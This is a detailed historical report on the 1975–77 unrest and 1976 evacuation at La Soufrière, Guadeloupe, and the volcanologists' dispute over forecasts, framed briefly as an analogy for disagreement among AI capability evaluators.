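# The 1976 evacuation of Basse-Terre, Guadeloupe: the volcanologists' public dispute and what it suggests for disagreement among AI evaluators

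## What was La Soufrière, and who was responsible for watching it?

La Soufrière is an active volcano in Guadeloupe, a French overseas department in the eastern Caribbean. In August 1976 the French authorities evacuated about 73,000 people from its foot because some scientists feared a deadly eruption. No such eruption happened, and the volcanologists quarrelled in public over whether it had ever been likely. People who test AI models face a similar problem. They run capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do, in this report mainly whether it could help cause serious harm), and the results are often ambiguous. Somebody then has to judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its developer has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back.

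A narrow sea channel separates Guadeloupe's two largest islands, Grande-Terre, which is low and made of limestone, and Basse-Terre, which is volcanic. La Soufrière stands in the south of Basse-Terre and, at 1,467 metres, is the highest mountain in the Lesser Antilles. The town of Saint-Claude is about 5 km from the volcano, and the administrative capital, also called Basse-Terre, is about 8 km away on the coast. The volcano's summit is a lava dome, a mass of stiff lava that piled up over the vent at the end of the last magmatic eruption. Deep fractures cut through the dome, and steam and sulphurous gas escape from them even in quiet years.

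### Steam or magma

In a phreatic eruption, heated groundwater explodes into steam and throws out old rock but no new magma. After the volcano's first explosion in July 1976, Tazieff (1976) described the process in *Rapport de la mission volcanologique au volcan de la Soufrière*. Underground water suddenly meets very hot rock, probably because an old fracture moves, and flashes to steam. The steam breaks the surrounding rock and carries out the debris, along with clay stripped from the fracture walls. Two observations supported this explanation: the dead plants on either side of the fracture showed that the gas had been no hotter than boiling water, and the ash contained old material but no fresh lava. He wrote that most eruptions of this kind are modest, but that in exceptional cases one is cataclysmic.

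Even modest phreatic eruptions can do harm. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) lists sideways blasts, ashfall, mudflows, acid gas and polluted groundwater among the hazards, and adds that a large phreatic eruption could make a flank of the volcano collapse.

In a magmatic eruption, new molten rock reaches the surface. The magma under La Soufrière is viscous, so gas does not escape from it easily, and the magma tends either to pile up into a dome or to explode. People in the Antilles most fear the pyroclastic flow, a fast, hot avalanche of gas, ash and rock that French writers call a *nuée ardente*. Most people have time to get out of the way of mudflows and ash, but not of a pyroclastic flow.

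Steam eruptions sometimes turn into magmatic ones. A steam explosion shows that heat is reaching the groundwater, but not why. Magma may be rising towards the surface, with the steam blasts as its first visible effect. Or a body of magma that has sat several kilometres down for centuries may have released a pulse of heat and gas without moving much. Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues (1983), in *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)*, thought that the hot water circulating inside the mountain can absorb such a pulse and so presumably holds back magmatic eruptions. They also thought that a more abrupt release of energy from the magma chamber could have led to an explosive eruption with pyroclastic flows.

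At other volcanoes, phreatic explosions have been followed by magmatic eruptions. On Montserrat, some 60 km from Guadeloupe, the eruption of 1995 began with phreatic explosions and later built a lava dome. Mount St Helens, in the north-western United States, was in a phreatic phase when Haroun Tazieff, who wrote the July report, visited it and called it a "Petite Soufrière". It then erupted magmatically in 1980 and killed 57 people. The account of Tazieff's visit comes from *Haroun Tazieff (1914-1998)* (Varet, 2009), a memoir by a colleague who stayed close to him until his death, so it is unlikely to have been made up to discredit him.

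### The record as it stood in 1976

La Soufrière's earlier phreatic eruptions had all died down without erupting magma. The Global Volcanism Program's *Soufrière Guadeloupe 1976 eruption*, a collection of monthly notices, includes what scientists reported to the Smithsonian Institution about the July explosion. They knew of phreatic eruptions in 1797, 1837–38 and 1956, and of one large magmatic eruption, radiocarbon-dated to about 1500. They thought the new activity was following the earlier phreatic pattern, but they also likened the volcano to those of Martinique and St Vincent, "which are capable of extremely violent activity".

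The fullest account of the earlier eruptions is a later one. Komorowski, Boudon and colleagues, in *Guadeloupe*, a chapter of a hazard atlas for the Lesser Antilles, count five phreatic eruptions between the arrival of European settlers in 1635 and the crisis of 1976:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1690 | Part of a summit spire collapsed after a strong regional earthquake; a new fissure threw out ash and blocks |
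| 1797–98 | Three days of ashfall in autumn, then further explosions until April, the last of them hurling metre-sized blocks |
| 1812 | Mild venting of ash and small rock fragments |
| 1836–37 | Ash over several months, ending with a large mudflow |
| 1956 | About a week of ash and gas from a new fracture; no evacuation |

The evidence for an eruption in 1690 is thin. It comes mainly from Jules Ballet, a nineteenth-century historian. In *La Soufrière et son histoire*, Sanner accuses him of mixing true and false without noticing. But a priest who climbed the volcano in 1696 described whitish, sulphurous ash, which that eruption may have left.

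The 1797–98 eruption is better documented, because a scientific party investigated it and published a report in 1798. It is also the best precedent for 1976, since the two eruptions were similar in size and length, although the Smithsonian notice listed its duration as a few days. Modern authors disagree about how good a precedent it is. Hincks and colleagues treat the year of increasing earthquakes before July 1976 as something earlier phreatic eruptions lacked, whereas Feuillard and colleagues note that people in the 1790s also felt earthquakes for about a year before the first ash. If Feuillard and colleagues are right, the long build-up of earthquakes before the 1976 eruption was weaker evidence of magma than it seemed.

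The written record of La Soufrière covers three centuries of steam activity, which is a short period for such a volcano. Tazieff put the absence of any violent eruption in that record first among his reasons for reassurance. But Komorowski and colleagues, in their atlas chapter, count seven dome eruptions with pyroclastic flows in the last 15,000 years, or roughly one every two thousand years, so a quiet stretch of three or four centuries would be expected whether or not the next eruption was close. In the most recent of the seven, the flows ran about 8 km down several valleys, which is the distance to the town of Basse-Terre. Researchers have dated that eruption variously to about 1440, 1530 and 1580; Hincks and colleagues use 1530.

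Almost none of this deeper history was known at the time. The first radiocarbon date for the island's volcanoes came in 1950, but researchers obtained the great majority from 1978 onwards. A 1:50,000 geological map of the whole island had existed since 1966, so Beauducel and Besson (2008) overstate slightly when they write in *The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)* that there was no geological map. But scientists had no detailed map of the volcano itself, showing what past eruptions had sent down each valley, until 1988.

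In its place they had a preliminary study by the geologist D. Westercamp. In July, Tazieff cited its finding that pyroclastic flows and pumice made up less than 25% of the volcano's deposits, and concluded that the risk of such flows was very small. But according to the atlas chapter, pyroclastic deposits on La Soufrière are scarce partly because rivers and landslides have carried them away, so their share of what remains understates how often the flows occurred.

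### The memory of 1902

On Martinique, the next French island to the south, Montagne Pelée erupted in 1902. *Natural hazards disaster management*, by Potter, Barker and colleagues, reports that a pyroclastic flow came down its flank at more than 100 miles an hour, destroyed the town of Saint-Pierre in less than two minutes and killed nearly 30,000 people. The Soufrière of St Vincent, which shares its name with Guadeloupe's volcano, erupted within 18 hours of Pelée.

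The sociologist Bernadette de Vanssay surveyed the Guadeloupe evacuees two years after their return. In *Les événements de 1976 en Guadeloupe* (1979), she traces the alarming rumours of March 1976, months before anything came out of the volcano, to the fear of a second Pelée. Tazieff also named flows of the Pelée type as the danger that islanders dreaded most, though he was trying to calm the fear.

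According to Hincks and colleagues, the predominant working hypothesis among scientists in 1976 was that a paroxysm, the most violent phase of an eruption, was more likely to come at or near the start than later, as they believe it did at Pelée. Under that hypothesis, officials could not wait for magma to appear before moving people and had to act on indirect signs. Tazieff assumed instead that at least two days would probably pass between the first eruptive signs and any paroxysm, which would leave time to clear the area.

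The regional record partly supports both sides. Feuillard and colleagues cite a count of historical eruptions at Lesser Antilles volcanoes with pyroclastic flows in their recent geological past. Such flows followed the onset of 5 of the 16 eruptions, and in at least two of those 5 the devastating flows came less than two days after the start. Most of the eruptions therefore produced no such flows, but some of those that did left less time than Tazieff allowed. The count comes from work published in 1978 and 1979, and it is not clear that anyone had it in 1976.

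### The observatory

The Institut de Physique du Globe de Paris (IPGP) was responsible for monitoring the volcano and ran observatories in Guadeloupe and Martinique. Georges Jobert directed the institute from August 1971 to August 1976. His *Report on the means given at I.P.G.P.*, an account of the institute's volcano work in those years, lists what he asked for, most of which he did not get.

The Guadeloupe laboratory, in Saint-Claude on the volcano's flank, dated from 1948 and began as an annex of the one in Martinique. The ministry never formally recognized its creation, and it had no mains connection until after the 1956 eruption. When Jobert took over, the two observatories shared a yearly budget of 45,000 francs. Guadeloupe had a staff of four (an assistant physicist, an assistant, a mechanic and an attendant) and still had four in August 1976.

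Jobert did increase the observatories' funding. He obtained 500,000 francs over three years from the higher-education directorate and 200,000 from the national institute for astronomy and geophysics, and raised the regular budget to 75,000 francs a year for each observatory. This paid for a modern seismological station, more earthquake sensors that sent their readings by radio, and automatic instruments for analysing gas. He had less success getting staff. He asked for posts every year, but in five years the directorate granted only one, an engineer for the central service in Paris. In the spring of 1976, when earthquake activity was already well above normal, it agreed that an electronics technician was absolutely necessary but said it could not provide one that year. It opened three posts in July, after the first explosion.

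Jobert was defending his own record, but people with no reason to flatter him also described a lack of resources. In March 1976, Tazieff publicly protested that the laboratory had too few instruments and staff to watch the volcano properly. De Vanssay records that a local newspaper said he had not been able to be as reassuring as people had hoped because he lacked the means.

The gaps mattered because scientists would have to judge whether magma was rising. One clue is the depth of earthquakes, which Feuillard and colleagues concede the network was poor at measuring. In mid-1975 it had five stations within an area about 5 km across, with none north of the volcano. Jobert had planned to calibrate the network in 1976. Another clue is swelling of the ground, and he had planned a levelling survey for 1977 to measure it. The first instruments to measure tilt during the crisis arrived in late August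 1976, about two weeks after the evacuation, and there was no baseline to compare their readings with.

### Who advised and who decided

Michel Feuillard headed the observatory in Guadeloupe and was its only physicist. No other senior scientist in this story lived beside the volcano. In November 1975 he warned the authorities that the earthquakes could lead to an eruption.

Haroun Tazieff, then 62, was by far the best known of them. Born in Warsaw and trained as an engineer, he had made his name with films and books about volcanoes, and for years had used the proceeds to pay for his expeditions. According to Varet, many academics looked down on him for this. Jobert brought him into IPGP to build up a volcanology service, which by 1976 consisted of Tazieff and one other person, the chemist François Le Guern. The extent of his authority is unclear. Varet calls him director of the institute's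 volcanological observatories from 1973. Allègre (1976), in a letter proposing to abolish the service that September, called it skeletal and told Tazieff that nobody had ever officially defined its formal ties to the Antilles observatories. Both had a stake in the matter, since Varet was Tazieff's friend and Allègre was removing him. Jobert's report mentions only a service that Tazieff was to develop, which fits Allègre's account better.

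Claude Allègre, who wrote that letter, succeeded Jobert as director of IPGP in August 1976, days before the evacuation. Robert Brousse, a professor at the university at Orsay, near Paris, headed the government's scientific committee and reached the island on 13 August. John Tomblin ran the Seismic Research Unit in Trinidad, which monitors volcanoes in the English-speaking islands. Before leaving for an expedition to Ecuador, Tazieff had suggested calling Tomblin if activity picked up again, and Tomblin came at the beginning of August at the prefect's invitation.

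The power to order an evacuation belonged to the prefect, the French state's representative in Guadeloupe, rather than to any of these people. The prefect in 1976 was Jean-Claude Aurousseau. After Feuillard's warning, the prefect's office asked for a contingency plan, which it officially issued at the end of March 1976. The plan marked out the danger zone and the places that would take people in. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) states that no well-founded and accepted emergency plan existed before the crisis, which is compatible with this account because the March plan was a response to the unrest. When the President of France visited in May, he asked for a policy of zero risk, which in practice meant accepting a high chance of a false alarm (a warning acted on when the feared event does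 not follow) to avoid deaths.

Formally, scientists assessed the danger and the prefect decided what to do about it, but in practice the division was blurred. De Vanssay observes that from the start of the crisis the prefect made decisions only after the scientists had given their diagnosis, and in line with it. *Challenges of Volcanic Crises on Small Islands States* (Komorowski, Morin and colleagues, 2017) adds that the authorities wanted one clear answer from volcanologists, when an honest answer would have been a range of more and less likely outcomes. Feuillard, Brousse and Tomblin came close to supplying that single answer on 15 August, when they told officials that the risk area had to be cleared. This was advice about what to do as much as about what the volcano might do. Tazieff, who held a very different view, was in Ecuador at the time.

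## What happened between July 1975 and June 1977?

By the time Feuillard, Brousse and Tomblin gave that advice, earthquakes under La Soufrière had been increasing for more than a year. The explosions continued for another six and a half months, and no magma reached the surface. The table follows the timeline that Hincks and colleagues compiled. Their earthquake counts for 1976 match the observatory's monthly totals, which Dorel and Feuillard published in *Note sur la crise sismo-volcanique à la Soufrière de La Guadeloupe 1975-1977* (1980).

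| Month | Earthquakes | Explosions | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1976 | 607 | 0 | Prefect issues the emergency plan |
| April–June | 2,026 | 0 | Plan becomes public on 23 April |
| July | 1,220 | 4 | First explosion on 8 July; 25,000 people flee, and nearly all return by 22 July |
| August | 5,989 | 4 | Evacuation, 12–15 August |
| September | 1,716 | 2 | Vieux-Habitants and northern Capesterre reopen on 15 September |
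| October | 2,315 | 3 | New access rules from 4 October |
| November | 1,040 | 4 | Government announces the return on 18 November |
| December | 399 | 0 | Evacuees may go home from 1 December |
| January 1977 | 312 | 6 | Explosions resume on 5 January |
| February | 179 | 2 | |
| March | 153 | 1 | Last explosion on 1 March |
| April–June | 66 | 0 | Official end on 15 June |

### A year of earthquakes

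Between 1956 and mid-1975 the observatory recorded an average of about 15 volcanic earthquakes a month, and people living nearby felt one every five months or so. This average is the usual baseline for the crisis, but earthquakes were less frequent in the last years before it. According to Dorel and Feuillard, the yearly total fell from nearly 300 in 1967 to fewer than 70 in both 1973 and 1974, which is about six a month. For the observatory staff, who had become used to this lower rate, the increase that followed was sharper than the baseline suggests.

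The earthquakes came in swarms, which are bursts of many small earthquakes with no single dominant shock. The first swarm lasted from 24 to 26 July 1975 and had 30 earthquakes, but people felt only one. The second ran from mid-November to the end of December and had 296. The third began in March 1976 and had reached 2,713 by the eve of the first explosion in July, though people felt only 59 of them. A fourth, much larger swarm followed in August.

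Officials worked on the emergency plan during the same months. They had a draft by 10 January 1976, and in February the prefect's office sent it to local authorities for confidential comment. On the night of 24 March the observatory recorded about 200 earthquakes, and some 200 residents decided to leave the area for good. The prefect issued the plan five days later. It had two levels of alert, with evacuation at the second, and left the details to the town halls. De Vanssay records that officials told the local newspaper people would have 72 hours to reach safety once the order came.

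The volcano had barely changed in appearance. The only visible warning Feuillard and colleagues mention is a minor landslide on 9 June, along an active fault next to the dome.

### The explosion of 8 July

The first explosion came at 8:55 a.m. on 8 July 1976. No particularly large earthquake preceded it. A column of fine ash rose from the summit and darkened the surrounding area for 20 to 40 minutes, depending on the source. The explosion opened a fracture about 400 metres long down the south-east side of the dome. A cold current of ash travelled about 1 km, and a mudflow travelled 3.5 km. The explosion threw out about 600,000 cubic metres of debris, which Hincks and colleagues put at 60% of the solid material from the whole eruption.

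About 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order, and by noon Saint-Claude and the town of Basse-Terre were almost empty. Feuillard had gone to the summit alone and declared the explosion harmless, and the prefect had not triggered even the first level of alert. Some families slept in their cars or in fields. Others lost track of one another in the rush, and all day the radio broadcast messages from people looking for relatives. There were few road accidents. Over the next two days the prefect moved about 1,400 people out of the hospitals and emptied the prison, although he was already asking everyone else to return to normal life.

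The return took about a week. Officials asked people to go back to work in Basse-Terre on 12 July, while women and children stayed in the reception centres, and families began to follow on 15 July. Many residents of Saint-Claude held out for guarantees about their safety and jobs. By 22 July nearly everyone was home.

In his report of 23 July, Tazieff explained that he had categorically declared the area safe, at least for 15 to 23 July, to shorten this voluntary evacuation as much as possible. He added that a longer and stronger eruption would probably be much harder to judge, and that officials would need to know when the danger would come to avoid keeping people away for too long. The explosions resumed on 24 July.

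### Four days in August

Three more explosions occurred between 24 and 27 July. Ash fell on Matouba, a farming village above Saint-Claude, and on 25 July its residents left to sleep in a school. In the first week of August the observatory was recording about 70 earthquakes a day. A rumour spread that hundreds of coffins had arrived from mainland France, and the prefect denounced it publicly. On 9 August another explosion sent a mudflow down a riverbed, carrying blocks of more than 100 kg.

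The evacuation began piecemeal on 12 August. The observatory recorded 347 earthquakes that day. The volcano was emitting ash that reportedly contained fresh (unaltered) volcanic glass, which scientists took as a sign of new magma near the surface. That evening officials cleared Matouba and part of Saint-Claude. The next day Brousse arrived from Paris at one o'clock and was on the volcano by three. At half past five the prefect ordered out the sick, the elderly and the people of Baillif, a small town on the coast. Two hours later he extended the order to everyone in southern Basse-Terre except civil servants. By then about 33,600 people had left or were leaving.

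It was calmer on 14 August, although ash was still falling. That evening the prefect requisitioned boats and sent them to Basse-Terre. At about 8:40 a.m. on the 15th he went on the radio and ordered the evacuation of the whole danger zone, which ran around the south of the island from Capesterre on the east coast to Vieux-Habitants on the west. Buses drove through the streets collecting people without cars, and 2,500 people left by sea. The remaining 40,000 or so were out by about 9 p.m., and Hincks and colleagues report no injuries.

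Counted from the first departures on 12 August, the evacuation took about three days, as officials had mentioned in March. But most people left on the last day, in little more than twelve hours, and in July 25,000 had left in a single morning without any organisation. People could therefore leave the area faster than the official figure implied, at least in daylight and with the roads intact, which affects any judgement about how long officials could have waited for clearer signs.

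Sources differ slightly on how many people were evacuated. De Vanssay and the Global Volcanism Program give 72,000, Hincks and colleagues give 73,600, and a poster by the volcano observatory, OVSG, gives 75,000. The highest figure may be the population of the zone, which Beauducel and Besson put at about 75,000, with 73,000 evacuated. The difference roughly matches the 2,000 people who Hincks and colleagues estimate refused to leave. The best round figure for those who left is 73,000. Since some people refused to leave, De Vanssay's statement that the region was completely deserted by ten that night cannot be quite right.

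### The strongest earthquakes, and an explosion at the summit

On 16 August, the day after the evacuation, people as far away as Pointe-à-Pitre, on Grande-Terre, felt the strongest earthquake of the crisis. Sources put its magnitude at 4.2 (Hincks and colleagues; Feuillard and colleagues), 4.5 (Dorel and Feuillard) or 4.6 (the first Smithsonian notice). De Vanssay, who worked largely from press and radio reports, describes a very strong explosion that evening and scientists fleeing their base in panic. Neither Dorel and Feuillard nor Hincks and colleagues list an explosion on that date, so the reports probably referred to the earthquake or the shaking that followed. The prefect ordered the observatory's staff out for 24 hours and put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

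The number of earthquakes peaked on 24 August, when the observatory counted 1,257. The Smithsonian notices and de Vanssay repeat that figure. Hincks and colleagues give 1,527, perhaps because somebody swapped two digits, though Feuillard and colleagues also write "more than 1500" in their abstract while giving 1,257 in their text. The lower figure is better. Dorel and Feuillard note that the day's total exceeded the whole previous month's, which was 1,220. August's total was 5,989, about 400 times the old monthly average.

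On the morning of 30 August the volcano exploded while seven volcanologists, including Tazieff and Allègre, were on the summit. Tazieff had returned to Guadeloupe the day before. Blocks up to a metre across fell around them and injured four people, including Tazieff, though none seriously. A new fracture split the south-eastern part of the dome. By volume this was the second-largest explosion of the eruption, but it endangered only the area around the summit. No explosion during the crisis threw blocks more than 1.6 km from the vent, and the nearest town was about 5 km away.

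### Life away from home

Only about a quarter of the evacuees, 18,500 people, spent the first night in a reception centre. The others stayed with relatives or friends, or rented somewhere. The centres were mostly schools, with too few toilets and far too few beds. On 17 August, 5,500 beds arrived from mainland France. The prefect banned alcohol in the centres and froze retail prices across the island. Doctors made daily rounds, but in one centre of 1,500 people only 156 agreed to an X-ray for tuberculosis.

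For the first three weeks, de Vanssay writes, people in Grande-Terre were generous. That changed after 3 September, when the island's elected council met the scientists and decided to extend the evacuation by a month. The evacuees included about 27,000 schoolchildren, and many of the schools that should have taken them in were full of evacuees. When term began on 15 September, some children had lessons in tents, and many schools taught one group in the morning and another in the afternoon. In Les Abymes, officials moved 193 people out of a school, some of whom ended up ten or twelve to a room. Young people from Capesterre complained that some host towns were cutting off water and electricity to make evacuees leave. One woman from Basse-Terre later told de Vanssay that people in Grande-Terre had called evacuees "magma".

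Work was also hard to find. Farmers had lost access to their land, and the plots officials offered them in Grande-Terre were stony. By 9 September, 500 craftsmen were out of work.

### Reopening in steps

Officials began letting people back into the zone within days, at first only for particular purposes. On 18 August livestock farmers went in to fetch their cattle and found hungry animals wandering through empty streets. De Vanssay records that on 24 August officials let Vieux-Fort's 1,500 residents go home, a week after moving them out. By the end of the month people could enter several of the outer communes to work during the day. Starting on 6 September, the roadblocks were open from 5:30 a.m. to 6 p.m., but anyone going to Basse-Terre, Gourbeyre or Saint-Claude still needed an individual permit.

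Vieux-Habitants and the northern part of Capesterre reopened fully on 15 September. The volcano had exploded the evening before, with a mudflow that Hincks and colleagues say ran for 8 km. Only about a quarter of the people of Vieux-Habitants returned at first, and few of them stayed overnight. When the volcano exploded again on 22 September, some of them left but were back by the afternoon.

From 4 October the prefect divided the zone into three parts. In Vieux-Habitants and northern Capesterre, life was officially normal. In southern Capesterre, Trois-Rivières and eastern Gourbeyre, people could come and go during the day. They could also sleep there at their own risk if they had transport out and had registered with the gendarmerie. The area closest to the volcano, including Basse-Terre and Saint-Claude, was open only from 5 a.m. to 6 p.m. Civil-protection staff were installing about forty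 warning sirens.

These relaxations came as the earthquakes were releasing less energy, even though their number rose from September to October. The count is a poor measure here because most of the earthquakes were now very small. In the energy figures that Feuillard supplied to the Global Volcanism Program, September's earthquakes released less than a twentieth of the energy of August's, and October's released even less.

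Many evacuees were in no hurry to go home. In the first half of October the prefect's staff asked 708 heads of household in the centres what they wanted to do. 265 were ready to go home under the existing rules, 216 wanted to stay in the centres, and 221 hoped to settle in Grande-Terre or somewhere closer to the zone. The survey covered only people from Capesterre, Trois-Rivières, Gourbeyre and Baillif, so it left out the two towns where reluctance to return was probably greatest. Some evacuees in every centre said that since the prefect had ordered them to leave, they would wait for him to order them back.

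Restrictions continued to ease. By 18 October three-quarters of Capesterre's population had returned, and from the end of the month people could go into Basse-Terre during the day without a permit. The explosions stopped on 10 November, after five in under two weeks. An international committee of scientists met in Paris from 15 to 18 November and judged the risk of a dangerous eruption to be low. Within hours of the committee's report, the government announced that everyone could go home from 1 December.

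### The return

About 7,000 people were still living in the centres when the government made its announcement. People returned slowly to Basse-Terre and Saint-Claude, partly because the schools were to stay in Grande-Terre until the end of term and the hospitals were still closed. Ash and sulphurous gas were still drifting over both towns. The market gardeners of Matouba, who were of Indian descent and lived closest to the volcano, went back straight away. De Vanssay explains that they had suffered badly from the heat in Grande-Terre, where people had not accepted them. By 18 December, with the school holidays beginning, the local newspaper judged that the town of Basse-Terre was about three-quarters back to normal.

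This slow return is probably why sources give different end dates for the evacuation. Beauducel and Besson use 1 December, the day the authorities let people go home. Hincks and colleagues use 15 December, as do Dorel and Feuillard, and the OVSG poster gives 5 January 1977, just after the schools in Basse-Terre reopened. The clearest end date for the official evacuation is 1 December, which means it lasted about three and a half months. Some accounts, including one passage in Hincks and colleagues, give six months, which is too long on any of these dates.

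### More explosions

On 5 January 1977, after 56 quiet days, the volcano began exploding again. It exploded nine times in eight weeks, and this time people were living below it. Ash fell heavily on Saint-Claude and Matouba in the middle of January, but apart from some panic in Matouba nobody fled. On the evening of 29 January, people 10 km away heard an explosion that threw half-metre blocks a kilometre from the summit, and ash on the road cut off Matouba and the neighbouring village of Papaye overnight. A Smithsonian notice called this explosion the largest of the eruption. It cannot have been the largest by volume, given how much material came out on 8 July, though it may have been among the loudest. The last explosion, on 1 March, contaminated drinking water with ash. De Vanssay reports that the people of Matouba left their homes again that month, at night, through knee-deep ash and mud.

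The earthquakes had been dying away throughout. The observatory recorded more explosions in January than in August, but only about a twentieth as many earthquakes. Feuillard and colleagues found the same lack of connection over the whole crisis. Surface activity did not noticeably increase in the days around any of the 30 earthquakes stronger than magnitude 3. A rising earthquake count was a reason to worry about activity underground, but it was little help in predicting the next explosion.

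There were 26 explosions in all. Dorel and Feuillard counted 16,467 earthquakes between July 1975 and April 1977, of which people felt 153. Hincks and colleagues, whose count continues into June, report 16,493. Neither the eruption nor the evacuation killed anyone. The crisis officially ended on 15 June 1977. The observatory recorded 15 earthquakes that month, the same as the old monthly average.

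## What did the scientists disagree about?

The scientists mostly agreed that the first explosions were phreatic. They disagreed about whether magma would follow, and about how much warning people would get if it did. The length of the warning mattered as much as the odds, because someone who thought a magmatic eruption unlikely could still want people evacuated if it might come within hours, and someone who took the danger seriously could let them stay if they would have days to leave.

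### Steam so far

Scientists from IPGP, the French atomic energy commission and Brousse's university at Orsay investigated the explosion of 8 July. They told the Global Volcanism Program that no new magma had come out. The ash had the same composition as the 1956 ash and matched the old rock of the cone. Feuillard had called the explosion phreatic the same day it happened, and the first Smithsonian notice, for which Tomblin was a contact, described it the same way.

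Jean-Christophe Sabroux, who was then a volcanologist and witnessed the dispute, wrote in *L'affaire de la Soufrière* (1996) that the scientists agreed in their diagnoses but differed considerably in their prognoses. Tazieff thought the eruption could well stay phreatic. Many others took the earthquakes, an apparent swelling of the ground and the reports of fresh glass as signs that magma was about to arrive.

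This agreement weakened on 12 August, when scientists began reporting fresh glass in the ash. A Smithsonian notice for 17 August mentions an analysis pointing to magma at about 900 °C. Anyone who believed these reports thought the steam was already carrying new magma. Scientists withdrew the reports in September, but for about five weeks the two sides did not fully agree even on what was coming out of the volcano.

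Sabroux, who sympathized with Tazieff, also complains that nobody seriously debated the quality of the measurements or what a magmatic eruption would mean for different areas. The second complaint is too harsh, because the French geological survey sent the prefect a risk map at the start of June. Hincks and colleagues record that Feuillard objected to the map because he thought it exaggerated the danger of pyroclastic flows. In July the survey's geologist prepared a further report for the prefect. Westercamp (1976), in *Dynamismes éruptifs et zonation des risques volcaniques à la Soufrière de Guadeloupe*, warned that such maps were still rather subjective because they depended on many factors, some of them hard to control.

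### Tazieff's week of calm

The French authorities for overseas departments and civil protection asked Tazieff to investigate the July explosion. He took five chemists with him. In his report of 23 July, he put the probability of an eruption within several days at almost zero. Because he assumed that any violent eruption would come with at least two days' warning, he concluded that people could count on about a week of calm from 17 July.

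The forecast moved forward a day at a time as long as no new eruptive activity changed the situation, so on 20 July it ran to about 27 July. It covered the foot of the volcano but not the summit. If a new eruptive phase began, he wanted the authorities to assign as many competent people as possible to forecast its course.

He gave thirteen numbered reasons, although one was only a promise of future gas analyses. He cited the volcano's history and deposits, and pointed out that earthquake crises in the Antilles had sometimes ended without an eruption. In April, the IPGP seismologist J. Dorel had listed four such crises for the Global Volcanism Program: St Vincent in 1947, St Kitts in 1950 and 1961, and Montserrat in 1966.

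Other reasons came from the explosion itself. It lasted twenty minutes at most and came through an old fracture whose earlier eruptions had done little harm. The flow of steam and gas was falling. The acidity of the water coming out with it fell roughly three-thousandfold, from a pH of 1.1 on 14 July to 4.6 on 17 July.

Tazieff's most interesting argument started from the pessimists' assumption that magma was rising. IPGP had located the earthquakes at depths of 2 to 6 km. Allowing for an error of 1 km, Tazieff placed them at least 1 km below the surface and 3 km on average. He wrote that even if they marked the top of a rising column of magma, it would need at least several months, and more probably several years, to get close to the surface, because La Soufrière's magma is fairly viscous. The weak point is the speed, since he gave no measured rate of ascent. The seismic network was also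 poor at measuring depth.

He was less sure what it meant that the earthquakes had continued after the explosion. He listed this among his reasons for reassurance, since the explosion had not made them worse. He also listed it first among his reservations, because its meaning was unclear and it showed that the ground was unstable. It could equally have meant that the explosion had not relieved whatever was causing the earthquakes.

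His other reservations were the relatively high proportion of sulphurous gas and the risk of mudflows. He called the risk of Pelée-type flows "très réduit" (very small). He concluded that the outlook was reassuring in the short term, but that officials should take the volcanic risks seriously over a longer period.

The volcano exploded again on 24 July, the day after the report was dated. Under Tazieff's own condition, the forecast should then have stopped renewing automatically until someone had reassessed the situation. Hincks and colleagues record that he reassured the prefect again on 26 July and left for Ecuador. He had left some collaborators in Guadeloupe and recommended Tomblin, but he was away for the next phase of the eruption, when his report had said forecasting would need the most expertise.

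Later summaries usually leave out the conditions Tazieff attached to his forecasts. Beauducel and Besson, for example, write that he announced "a total absence of risk" in mid-July. He did declare the inhabited area safe in categorical terms, to get people home, but his written forecast was for about a week and depended on nothing changing. He had also been cautious in April, when he told a government meeting in Paris that the unrest was unexceptional, but that he could not exclude a serious outcome and that important precautions were necessary.

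### A stronger claim in 1979

The "no risk" summary is a better description of what Tazieff wrote after the crisis. Tazieff (1979), in *What is to be forecast*, gave six arguments for having been reassuring:

1. Volcanologists who are used to erupting volcanoes do not frighten easily, and this had helped to keep people calm.
2. The eruption looked phreatic, and if it was, an explosion stronger than the first was extremely unlikely.
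3. The fumaroles (steam vents) were below 200 °C, far too cool for fresh magma to be nearby.
4. The composition of their gas, about 99% water vapour, had not changed for three years.
5. The volcano had thrown out only old rock.
6. The earthquakes came from depths of 2 to 6 km, so the rock there had to be solid, and the fumaroles ruled out magma any higher up. Any magma therefore lay below 6 km.

He concluded that there had been no danger of pyroclastic flows or any other magmatic hazard. This goes well beyond his report of July 1976, although much of the evidence is the same:

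| Subject | July 1976 report | 1979 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes 2–6 km down | Even if they marked rising magma, it was months or years away | They proved there was no magma above 6 km |
| Gas | Acidity falling, but a relatively high proportion of sulphurous gas | Composition unchanged and typical of a quiet volcano |
| Continuing earthquakes | Meaning unclear; a reason for caution | No longer a reason for caution |
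| Pelée-type flows | Risk very small | No danger |

The first argument is about volcanologists and has no bearing on what the volcano would do. The second was right about La Soufrière, since no later explosion threw out as much material as the first, but a year after the paper appeared, the phreatic phase at Mount St Helens ended very differently. The absence of fresh lava was good evidence about past explosions but weaker evidence about the next one.

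The gas evidence was weaker than it seemed. Feuillard and colleagues explain that scientists took their samples in relatively quiet periods, for safety, and that the gases kept reacting inside the sample containers, so an unchanged composition does not show much. One would also expect cool fumaroles if groundwater was absorbing heat from below, as Feuillard and colleagues later proposed.

The earthquake argument has two problems. Magma can rise through solid rock in a narrow crack, so a layer of rock that produces earthquakes can still contain magma. Also, some of the earthquakes were shallower than the 2 to 6 km the argument assumes. The Global Volcanism Program notices place some on 21 and 25 August at or above sea level, which is less than 1.5 km below the summit. These depths were uncertain, but so were the ones Tazieff relied on.

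A disagreement about method underlay the six arguments. Tazieff called his own approach "naturalistic", meaning that a volcanologist collects measurements of every kind at erupting volcanoes, looks for connections between them, and only then tries to interpret them. He called his opponents' approach "modelistic" because they fitted instrument readings to a simple theory of rising magma. He granted that earthquake and tilt measurements had predicted eruptions at volcanoes with very fluid magma, such as Kilauea in Hawaii. But he argued that they had never worked satisfactorily at explosive volcanoes, probably because viscous magma rises too slowly to produce a clear series of ever shallower earthquakes.

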